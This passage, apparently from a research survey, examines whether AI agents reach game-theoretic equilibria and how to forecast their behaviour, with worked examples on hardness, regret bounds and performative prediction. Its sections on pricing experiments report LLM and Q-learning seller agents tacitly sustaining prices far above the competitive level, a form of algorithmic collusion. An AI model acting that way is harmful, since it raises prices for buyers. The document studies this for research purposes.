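Paes Leme and colleagues cite a proof by Juncheng Li and Pingzhong Tang that finding an autobidding equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and take it as evidence that bidders may converge slowly or not at all. Hardness describes how the work of finding an equilibrium grows as markets get larger, so it can't explain why three particular bidders cycle. Those bidders follow a learning rule that moves around an equilibrium without reaching it.

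### Language models that alternate

Some language models cycle between actions even without a game-theoretic reason to. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play 19,200 ten-round games, using four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and four types of two-action game. Without communication, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time on average, more than the 50% maximum expected from an agent that chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

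The clearest case is a game called Harmony, where A is better than B whatever the other player does. If both play A, each earns 5, and if both play B, each earns 0. Copies of Qwen 2.5 7B played 600 games against each other, and in 591 of them both agents switched between A and B every round. In nearly three quarters of those games, both played A in one round and both played B in the next, so each averaged 2.5 per round instead of 5.

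None of the theoretical obstacles applies here, because each agent has a dominant action. Best-response players would settle at once, and so would the learning rules that cycle in matching pennies, so the switching comes from the models. When each agent could send its partner a short, non-binding message before every round, the average rate of switching fell to 18.9%. The effect varied greatly between models, and the messages increased switching in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the agents would eventually have stopped switching.

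### Prices that settle above the one-shot equilibrium

Steady behaviour does not prove that agents have found the single-round equilibrium. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers, each with costs of 1 per unit. In the single-round equilibrium, each seller charges 1.33 and earns about 0.08. If the sellers acted as a monopoly, each would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20.

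A seller that expects its rivals to charge 2.05 can earn more in that round by undercutting them. Under Lee's demand formula, its best price is about 1.60, which earns 0.36. But if the rivals respond by charging 1.33 forever, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, undercutting earns a discounted total of about 1.09, while staying at 2.05 earns 2.01. Charging the monopoly price is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, for the same reason that grim triggers can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This holds whenever each round counts for at least about 57% as much as the one before.

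In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs reach such prices by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, which means they kept a running estimate of how much each action would eventually earn in each situation, and usually chose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random. In a two-seller version of this market, the programs settled on prices well above the one-shot equilibrium without communicating. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, as the repeated-game explanation requires. Other researchers dispute how general this is. Lee cites work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, and by Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, showing that high prices can also arise because programs explore too little to discover that undercutting is profitable.

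In a field study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. Margins alone aren't enough to tell whether the software had learned to punish price cuts.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer extended the laboratory result to language models in 2024. They put agents built on GPT-4 in the two-seller market for 300 rounds and told them to maximize long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the one-shot equilibrium price. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how much more they charged. The agents' written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war.

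### Markets with several models

GPT-4 is now old, and competing sellers may well use different models. Lee's experiment, published in October 2026, used the cheapest current model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek "flash" model. Reasoning was turned off or set to its minimum. Lee ran eleven combinations of these models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. The agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices and their own sales and profits, but never the demand formula.

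The table shows eight of the combinations, measured over the last 50 rounds. The profit index is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium and 100 at the monopoly price. A run counts as settled if at most five of those rounds contain a price change of more than half a cent.

| Sellers | Average profit index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Gemini | 72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 79 | 1.91 | 19 |
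| Four DeepSeek | 24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| One of each | 2 | 1.41 | 5 |

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. Half the DeepSeek markets ended near the one-shot equilibrium after a series of one-cent undercuts, while the others settled higher. In four of the Gemini markets, prices stopped changing at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each seller earned about 0.03. Lee's formula implies that a seller who cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54, or 16 times as much, until the others reacted. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium from which nobody had an incentive to deviate. They hadn't tried the prices that would have proved them wrong, much like the Bayesian players who never learn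 that they are playing matching pennies.

Even the more profitable markets may not be in a repeated-game equilibrium, because the punishment for undercutting is weak. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in the round following a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. A seller that charges 2.00 while the others charge 2.05 earns about 13% more than it would by matching them. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened at the highest price and helped keep prices up, but its rivals settled a few cents lower and took more of the sales.

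Prices in the GPT markets never settled. In 14 of 20 runs they drifted well above the monopoly level, and in two they fell below cost. Theorems about cycling don't explain this, because they concern players who respond to payoffs, and the GPT agents' written plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to rivals' prices. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling, whichever model the other two sellers used.

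A forecaster who had tested each model only in markets of four identical copies would have missed some of this. The profit index was 2 with one seller of each model, compared with an average of 40 across the four single-model markets. The evidence for any particular effect of mixing is weak, because none is statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures. Lee also used only one set of instructions, and Fish and colleagues' results suggest that different wording could change the prices.

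### The same contribution at every level of risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents change their behaviour when the equilibrium changes in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the total falls short of the target of 120 units, or 20 each if split equally, then with probability p everyone loses whatever they have kept.

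When p is below 1, the game has two kinds of equilibrium: either nobody contributes, or the pool reaches exactly 120 and nobody gives more than 40p. The second kind exists only if p is at least 1/2. Suppose everyone gives 20. At a risk of 90%, a player who gave nothing instead would expect to keep only 4 units rather than 20, so equal shares are an equilibrium. At a risk of 10%, the same player would expect to keep 36. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, equal shares are then only a 0.4-approximate equilibrium.

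Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). In groups of identical agents, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where contributing can only lose money. An analyst who watched only high-risk games would have concluded that these agents were playing an equilibrium, even though they gave the same amount regardless of the risk.

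Most models still contributed at zero risk when the prompt was worded more neutrally, but most contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from giving little at low risk to giving an equal share at high risk. Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't fully explain the other models' behaviour, because several models, when asked separately which of two plans would earn more, changed their answer correctly as the risk changed but kept contributing the same amount.

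The agents also failed to adapt to their partners. An agent grouped with five scripted players who never contributed could not reach the target alone, yet no model consistently gave nothing. In mixed groups where the others gave exactly their share, one agent that held back in the last round could leave the pool just short of 120.

Huynh and colleagues then used these payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. Changing only the size of the population can change the result. In a population of one six-player group, the model that gave least would spread, because whoever gives less than the others in a group keeps more. In a larger population that mixes at random, the model that gave exactly its share would do best at moderate and high risk.

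In other experiments too, the outcome depends on the model and the prompt. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that most models play a best response when the prompt tells them to. If the prompt asks them to maximize their payoff over several rounds and they know the game isn't zero-sum, they try to maximize the group's total instead, which moves play away from the Nash equilibrium. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that levels of cooperation differed markedly between models placed in the same network with the same incentives.

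In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from Microsoft in 2025, customers' agents searched for businesses' agents and bought from them. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a good offer. Businesses that noticed this would have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their products.

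### Near an equilibrium, or better than one

Agents find equilibria most easily when they only have to agree. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli paired language-model agents at random, in groups of at least 24, and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the whole group soon used a single name. Every shared name is an equilibrium of this game, but some won much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them at the start, so testing agents one at a time would not have predicted the group's choice.

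Earlier models did less well when interests partly conflicted. In a 2025 study, Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models play ten-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, much like a grim trigger player. In a game where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, it kept choosing its own preferred option instead of taking turns. It could predict that its partner would alternate, but it adapted better only when prompted to state a prediction before acting.

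In 2024, Chanwoo Park and colleagues measured the regret of GPT-4 and other models. Average regret often fell over time, as it would for a no-regret learner, but they also found simple payoff sequences on which GPT-4's average regret did not fall. Even if average regret approached zero, that would not determine what the agents do from round to round.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) placed GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in a market against a rival that always played its equilibrium strategy. GPT-4 did best at finding the equilibrium response, though each model had only three runs. Because the rival never adapted, the experiment tested optimization more than mutual prediction.

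*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which language-model agents would approach an equilibrium without special training. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the agents must infer their opponents' strategies from the record of play and respond well to them, which brings them close to an equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. Agents that predict only the next move and respond to it can still approach an equilibrium of a single round. Akata's and Huynh's experiments suggest that responding is the weaker step, since the models sometimes identified the better action but didn't take it.

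A group can also do better than a Nash equilibrium. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested thirteen models in games played once, without communication. Each agent's only information about the others was that they were copies of the same model. In two-player games with up to ten actions per player, two of the most advanced models consistently beat the Nash equilibrium payoff, and in several types of game they came close to the best joint result. Nash's definition assumes that players randomize independently, but copies of a model may reason alike, so their choices can match. Most of the models with downloadable weights gained less, and their gains varied sharply from game to game. In team games with four or more interchangeable agents, performance fell substantially, especially when there were many possible actions.

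## What can be predicted about a population of agents

The remark that the market probably can't find an equilibrium if your laptop can't comes from the computer scientist Kamal Jain.

One argument for doubting that markets always reach equilibrium quickly treats the market as a computation that anyone could simulate. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, gives the conditions: a computer must be able to simulate each participant's decisions in polynomial time, and the numbers of participants and rounds must also be polynomial. For example, if a thousand bidding programs each bid a thousand times a day and use a million computer steps per bid, they use 10¹² steps a day, which one processor running a billion steps a second can repeat in about 17 minutes. If markets like this reached equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds in every game, simulating them would find equilibria in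 polynomial time, which is impossible unless PPAD equals P.

The argument is less certain for people, because nobody can write down how a human trader decides. Roughgarden replies that there is no evidence that people are better at finding equilibria than polynomial-time algorithms. Biggar and colleagues describe another common defence of the Nash equilibrium, that players will eventually reach it, but this supports a forecast for next year only if they reach it by then.

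### Do real markets contain the hard games?

The best counterexample to Jain's remark is a system for assigning university courses. Students get nearly equal budgets of artificial money and report which schedules they prefer. The software looks for course prices at which every student gets the best schedule they can afford and no course is overfilled. Finding such prices, even approximately, is PPAD-complete. Older software took about a day on a fleet of cloud servers. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that solves their largest real cases in under an hour on an ordinary laptop. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) reports a time of under ten minutes for a large business school.

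Budish and colleagues suggest that laptops may be able to find many other market equilibria. Their data come from only a few university programmes, and two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells the software. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) notes that an earlier algorithm for the same problem usually did better than theory guaranteed, but fell short of the guaranteed accuracy on some instances.

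The new algorithm mostly adjusts prices as a market might, raising them for oversubscribed courses and lowering them for undersubscribed ones. But at each step it also solves an optimization problem to find tiny changes to students' budgets that would balance supply and demand, which requires collecting everyone's preferences in one place. The result is therefore better evidence of what an analyst with full data can calculate than of what traders would reach by themselves.

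Other replies point to classes of games whose equilibria are easier to find. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are, as with traffic on a road. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* cites a polynomial-time method for finding approximate equilibria of a broad class of these games, to any fixed accuracy. *The Complexity of Coordination* reports that simple agents on a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many connections, reach an equilibrium in reasonable time. It concludes that computational complexity doesn't reduce the empirical relevance of the equilibrium concept. That conclusion is too broad, because agents may not reach an equilibrium on other kinds of network. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* says economists can't assume that players will reach a Nash equilibrium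 unless they can explain what is special about the game.

A third reply is that agents only need to reach an approximate equilibrium. Daskalakis agrees that a fast approximation algorithm would restore much of the equilibrium's predictive power, because strategic behaviour could then in principle converge to approximate equilibria. Such algorithms exist when the allowed error ε is fairly large, but probably not for every constant ε.

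The reply also depends on how we measure closeness to equilibrium. In congestion games, players who ignore small absolute gains settle quickly. Roughgarden reports that players who instead ignore any saving below 1% of their current cost still settle in polynomial time if they all have the same options and no cost jumps too sharply when one more player arrives. If players have different options, they can need exponentially many moves, and finding such an approximate equilibrium by any method is PLS-hard.

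### What hardness means for the forecaster

If agents can't find an equilibrium, it is not a useful forecast of their behavior, so a forecaster does not need to find it either. The forecaster needs to predict what the agents will do instead.

If the agents reach an equilibrium in reasonable time, a forecaster with copies of them can predict their behaviour by running the copies. A forecaster without copies can often watch the real market instead. Once play has settled, yesterday's behaviour is a good forecast of tomorrow's, and anyone who knows the payoffs can quickly check whether that behaviour is an approximate equilibrium.

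Forecasting is especially hard when the forecaster can neither run the agents nor observe their play. A regulator considering a new auction rule, for example, has no record of play under it. The bidders may eventually settle at an equilibrium after years of trading, using far more computation than the regulator has available in advance. To predict that equilibrium, the regulator would have to calculate it from the payoffs alone, which is the problem that PPAD-hardness describes.

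### Several equilibria

A forecaster who can calculate equilibria may still find too many to predict which one the agents will reach. Suppose two companies' purchasing agents each choose between an old data format and a new one that works better, but only if both agents use it.

| | Agent B: new | Agent B: old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A: new | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent A: old | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agents choosing the new format is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the old one. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses the new format with probability 3/4. The new format's expected payoff is then 3/4 × 4 = 3, the same as the old format's, and the agents choose different formats 37.5% of the time. The prediction that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium is therefore compatible with complete adoption of the new format, no adoption and frequent mismatches.

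In a small game, an analyst can list all the equilibria. With two agents and ten actions each, there are about a million ways to choose which actions each agent might use, and a computer can test each one by solving linear inequalities. In a large game, a forecaster might instead ask one question about the whole list, such as whether any equilibrium gives both agents a high payoff. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that this question is NP-hard.

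*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) covers many such questions with a single construction, which turns a logical formula with n variables into a two-player game. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several statements to be true. A player can opt out, make a statement such as "x is true", name a variable, or name a clause. The table shows a player's payoff for each of its actions.

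| Player's action | Other opts out | Other makes a statement | Other names a variable or clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Make a statement | −2 | 1, or −2 if the two statements contradict each other | −2 |
| Name a variable | −2 | 2, or 2 − n if the statement is about that variable | −2 |
| Name a clause | −2 | 2, or 2 − n if the statement satisfies that clause | −2 |

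Both players opting out is always an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 each. Suppose the formula has two clauses, "at least one of x and y is true" and "at least one of x and y is false". Both players choose evenly at random between "x is true" and "y is false", which together satisfy the formula, and each earns 1 on average. A player who names a variable instead gets 0 or 2 with equal probability, which also averages 1. Naming either clause averages 1 too, because exactly one of the two statements satisfies each clause. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is also an equilibrium.

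If the players instead mix between "x is true" and "y is true", neither statement satisfies the second clause. A player who names that clause earns 2 every time, so the mix is not an equilibrium. In general, the game has one equilibrium for each way of satisfying the formula, plus the one in which both players opt out, which makes three in the example.

Finding one equilibrium of this game is trivial, but determining whether there are others requires solving SAT. It is therefore NP-hard to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, whether both players can earn at least a given amount in equilibrium, or whether a player ever uses a particular action in equilibrium. Counting the equilibria is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

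Gilboa and Zemel's proof starts from a different problem, which Roughgarden illustrates with a company that wants a committee of 15 mutually compatible people from a staff of 150. In the corresponding game, each player names one of the 150 people and chooses to be "nice" or "mean", which gives each player just 300 actions. If both are nice, they each earn slightly over 1 for naming the same person, 1 for naming two compatible people and 0 for naming two incompatible ones. A mean player takes 15 from a nice one who names the same person, so naming anyone too often is risky. Both players can average 1 + 1/450 in equilibrium only by spreading their choices evenly over 15 mutually compatible people.

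Linear programming is a fast way to answer the same questions about correlated equilibria in games with an ordinary payoff table. Limits found this way, such as the one on crashes at the crossing, also hold for Nash equilibria, although they may be loose.

### Methods that select one equilibrium

Economists have proposed rules for picking a single equilibrium. In the tracing procedure, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1975 and developed with Reinhard Selten, each player starts with a prior belief about what the others will do. Each payoff is (1 − t) times its value under the prior beliefs plus t times its value against the others' actual strategies. The players therefore respond only to their prior beliefs at t = 0 and play the real game at t = 1. The procedure follows the equilibrium as t increases from 0 to 1.

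Suppose each purchasing agent initially thinks that the other will adopt the new format with probability 1/2. The new format then has an expected payoff of 2 and the old one 3, so both agents start with the old one. As t grows, the new format's expected payoff falls as 2(1 − t) because the other agent isn't using it, so neither switches. If the prior probability is above 3/4, both start with the new format and keep it. The procedure gives a single forecast, but the forecast depends on priors that someone has to supply.

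Another method starts with agents that choose at random and follows their behaviour as they become more sensitive to payoffs. The old format is better against an agent that chooses each format half the time, so the agents drift towards it. Under the standard formula, the probability of choosing the new format falls from 50% at zero sensitivity to 6% at a sensitivity of 1, and approaches zero as sensitivity increases further.

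These paths are short, but others are not. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding the equilibrium that the tracing procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. The same holds for the equilibria that Lemke and Howson's algorithm finds, whichever action it exempts at the start. A selection method requires the equilibrium at the end of one particular path. Anyone can check that a proposed answer is an equilibrium, but there is no known quick way to check that the path leads to it.

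The proof builds games in which tracing the equilibrium follows the line in an END-OF-A-LINE instance. Goldberg and colleagues also show that the path can reverse direction exponentially many times, so t has to fall before it can rise again. If a real market changed in this way, the equilibrium the agents were following would disappear at each reversal, and they would have to jump to a different one.

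The result limits forecasting less than it seems to. If agents followed a path with exponentially many steps, they wouldn't reach its end either. A forecaster would need to know how far along the path they are, and could find out by following it for as many steps as the agents have taken.

A forecaster could also ask only for an equilibrium at which agents might plausibly stay. Kontogiannis and colleagues explain why equilibria of index +1 are the natural candidates. Under a broad family of learning dynamics, an isolated equilibrium can attract all nearby play only if its index is +1. An isolated equilibrium also has index +1 exactly when it can be made the game's only equilibrium by adding actions that are worse than the existing ones when the other agents play that equilibrium.

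In the format game, the two equilibria in which both agents choose the same format have index +1, and the mixed equilibrium has index −1. The test therefore rules out the forecast of frequent mismatches, but it rules out neither of the other two. Passing the test is necessary for stability but not sufficient, since a particular learning rule may still move away from an equilibrium of index +1.

Finding an equilibrium of index +1 is PPADS-complete, by a 2026 theorem, so this modest requirement doesn't make the search easier and may make it harder. The requirement is still a useful filter, because the index of a known equilibrium in a nondegenerate two-player game is quick to calculate.

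### Forecasts that don't require an equilibrium

Several methods predict something about the agents without finding an equilibrium.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Main way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret bounds | The rules, the agents' values and a limit on their regret | A guaranteed minimum, such as total value | The agents have high regret, or the minimum is too low to be useful |
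| Sink equilibria | The payoffs, for agents that best-respond one at a time | The combinations of actions that can recur forever | There are too many combinations, or agents learn differently |
| Chain recurrence | The exact learning rule | The regions where play can end up | The region may include everything |
| Simulation | Copies of the agents and their environment | A sample of possible histories | The horizon is long, or the agents change |

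Regret bounds are part of the study of the "price of anarchy", which measures the harm that self-interested behaviour causes (Roughgarden, *Research Overview*). Consider a repeated auction for an advertising slot in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The slot is worth $10 to bidder A and less to everyone else, so the best outcome is that A wins every round. Suppose no bidder has any regret over a long record of play, and A's average profit is u per round.

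If A had always bid some fixed amount b, it would have won at least all the rounds in which the actual highest bid was below b, with a profit of 10 − b each time. Since A has no regret, this can't have earned more than u on average. So the highest bid was below b in at most a fraction u/(10 − b) of the rounds. Adding up these limits over all values of b shows that the average winning bid is at least

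10 − u − u ln(10/u).

The value the auction creates is the bidders' profits plus what they pay. A's profit is u, and the others' average profits can't be negative, because they could have bid zero. So the slot creates an average value of at least 10 − u ln(10/u) per round. This bound is lowest when u = 10/e (about $3.68), where it equals 10 × (1 − 1/e), or about $6.32. Any no-regret play therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, even if the bids cycle forever.

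A platform that knows A's profit can establish a higher minimum. If u is $1, for example, the minimum is $7.70. Small regrets weaken the guarantee only slightly. With four bidders who each have an average regret of at most 5 cents, it falls from $6.32 to $6.12. In 2013, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos extended the 1 − 1/e guarantee to many simultaneous first-price auctions, under a condition that rules out items worth more together than separately.

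The guarantee only weakly limits who wins and what they pay. If the slot is worth $4 to the next-highest bidder, it implies only that A wins at least 39% of the rounds. It also assumes that bidders want profit, so autobidders that maximize value subject to a spending target need separate guarantees.

### Where play can end up

Sink equilibria, which Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced in 2005, describe agents that take turns playing best responses. In a graph of the game, each point is a combination of actions, and an arrow connects two points if one player can move from the first to the second by switching to a best response. A sink equilibrium is a set of points that no arrow leaves and in which every point can be reached from every other. If a randomly chosen player moves at each step, play always ends up in such a set and then keeps visiting every point in it.

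The crossing has two sinks, each a single point where one car goes and the other stops. If both cars start by stopping, whichever moves first will go, so each sink has probability 1/2. The method therefore also handles equilibrium selection, provided we know the starting point and the order of moves.

In Shapley's game from the section on cycling, the only sink consists of the six cells in which one player earns 1. The other three cells, where both earn 0, have arrows leading into the sink and none leading back. These three cells should therefore eventually stop occurring, whereas in the Nash equilibrium they occur in a third of all rounds.

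A computer can find the sinks of a two-player game in seconds when each player has 1,000 actions, since there are only a million points. With fifty agents and two actions each, there are 2⁵⁰ points, or about a quadrillion. The forecast also applies only to agents that respond this way. Agents that experiment at random, for example, will sometimes leave a sink.

Chain recurrence extends the idea to any continuous learning rule. Biggar and colleagues define two points as belonging to the same chain-recurrent component if, for any ε above zero, we can get from each to the other by following the dynamic and occasionally jumping a distance of at most ε. The jumps can represent rounding errors. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every such system converges to these components, and that some quantity falls steadily along the way. A learning rule that never reaches an equilibrium therefore still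 converges to a component.

The component that play ends up in can be too large to give a useful forecast. In matching pennies, replicator dynamics follows closed orbits around the equilibrium. A small jump moves the players to a neighbouring orbit, and enough small jumps can take them anywhere, so all pairs of strategies form a single component and the forecast rules out nothing. At the crossing, by contrast, the only components that attract nearby play are the two points where one car goes and the other stops.

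### Running the agents

Simulation requires no theory of how the agents behave. A run of the four-seller pricing experiment in the previous section takes only 800 decisions, so an analyst with access to the models can repeat it many times and see how the results vary. The analyst can also test a rule that nobody has used yet, as the regulator in the earlier example needs to do.

Budish and colleagues used simulation to test whether students could get better courses by misreporting their preferences. In theory, the possible gain disappears in a large enough market, but no school has enough students for this guarantee to apply. They therefore wrote a program that altered one student's reported course ratings step by step, re-ran the allocation after each change, and kept the changes that helped. At two of three schools, it found few or no ways to gain.

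At the third, it found a simple trick that the researchers had not predicted in more than a year of studying the algorithm. One of the system's fairness rules requires that certain students not envy others' schedules. A student can exploit this rule by understating the value of a course with spare seats. The student still gets the course but now appears to envy someone else's schedule, so the software has to respond. When the researchers ran the search again with a stricter fairness rule that accounts for such courses, the gains were much smaller.

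Simulation is less reliable over long horizons, especially if the market is chaotic. If a simulation starts a millionth away from the real market and the gap doubles every 100 rounds, the gap passes 0.1 after about 1,700 rounds. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only about 1,000 rounds. Averages over many runs may still be accurate after that, but a forecast of a particular round's prices won't be.

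Even without chaos, there may be no faster way to predict the distant future of a group of programs than to simulate every round. Predicting the group's state after exponentially many rounds is PSPACE-hard in general. Over months or years, companies also replace their models and rewrite their prompts, so the simulated agents are no longer the ones in the market.

### Many agents, one model

Suppose 100 companies use trading agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of misreading a certain news item and selling. If the agents err independently, one sells on average, and the chance that ten or more sell is about 1 in 13 million. If all 100 run the same model and make exactly the same mistakes, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that they all sell at once. A forecaster who tests agents one at a time can predict the average correctly but badly underestimate the risk of a crash.

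Partial correlation matters too. If each of N agents chooses an action with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation r, the share that chooses it has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) × (1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)).

For 100 independent agents and p = 1/2, this standard deviation is five percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, it is 16.5 points, and increasing the population to a million only reduces it to 15.8. Large populations are normally easier to predict because individual differences cancel out, but errors that the agents share do not cancel out.

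Nash equilibrium assumes that agents randomize independently, so it is the wrong concept for agents that don't, and correlated equilibria may not fit either. Suppose two cars at a crossing run identical software, receive identical inputs and use the same random numbers. They will either both stop or both go. No mixture of those two outcomes is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because one car could do better by always going if they sometimes both stop, or by always stopping if they sometimes both go. The cars need some difference between them that a rule can use, such as position, so that the car on the right goes first.

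Shared random numbers also undermine the regret bounds. Multiplicative weights guarantees a player low regret only if the other players' actions don't depend on the random numbers that player uses in the current round. Two copies that share those numbers violate this condition, so each can have high regret even though both follow a no-regret rule.

Shared models can make forecasting easier in other ways. If 1,000 agents run on four models, and all copies of a model receive the same inputs, the forecaster can treat them as four players. Copies may also coordinate better than strangers, as some of the language models in the previous section did. In practice, copies will have different prompts and histories, so their choices will differ to some degree. A forecaster can estimate how much by giving many copies realistic variations of the same situation and measuring the correlation between their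 choices.

### Forecasts that change the market

A published forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a platform announces a forecast x for tomorrow's average price, and sellers react so that the actual price is 4.40 − 1.2x dollars. The only forecast that comes true is $2.00. If the platform announces $1.00, the price is $3.20. If it then announces $3.20, the price is $0.56. The error grows by 20% each time the platform uses the latest price as its next forecast.

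Machine-learning researchers study this problem as performative prediction. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that people generate in response to it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. Such a model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium between the forecaster and the people who react. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once people's reactions are taken into account, which corresponds to a game in which the forecaster moves first and anticipates those reactions.

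Whether repeated retraining converges depends on ρ, which measures how strongly the data react to the model relative to the shape of the loss function. Retraining always converges when ρ is below 1. In the price example, with squared error as the loss, ρ is 1.2. If the reaction were 3.60 − 0.8x instead, ρ would be 0.8 and the error would shrink by 20% with each retraining.

When ρ is above 1, other methods can sometimes succeed where retraining fails. In the example with ρ = 1.2, the platform can announce the midpoint between its last forecast and the resulting price. Starting from $1.00, it would announce $2.10 and then $1.99. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that no such fix works efficiently in general unless PPAD equals P. Finding an approximately stable model with many parameters is PPAD-complete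 even if ρ is only slightly above 1, the loss is squared error and the reaction is linear. For an accuracy of ε = 0.001, the theorem already applies at a ρ of about 1.07.

In the reduction, T is a map whose fixed points are hard to find, and people react to a forecast x by producing the outcome 0.9x + 0.1T(x). This outcome equals x exactly when T(x) equals x, so a stable forecast is a fixed point of T. If T at most doubles the distance between any two points, ρ is at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. Finding a stable forecast can therefore be as hard as the original problem even when people react mildly. The reduction loses some accuracy, since an error of 0.001 in the forecast corresponds to an error of 0.01 in the fixed point.

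Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without assuming any conjecture, that a forecaster who can learn about people's reactions only by retraining on them may need exponentially many rounds to find a stable model. But they give a fast algorithm for the case where ρ exceeds 1 by no more than about ε⁴.

Finding an optimal model is also hard. In strategic classification, people change their data to get a better decision from a classifier, as when loan applicants adjust their finances to pass a credit check. Earlier work showed that finding the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even finding a classifier that can't be improved by changing a single label is PLS-hard.

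Keeping a forecast private can stop it from changing the predicted behavior, but not if the forecaster's own agents act on it. A retailer that predicts its rivals' bids and adjusts its own bidder accordingly changes the results that the rivals' bidders learn from.
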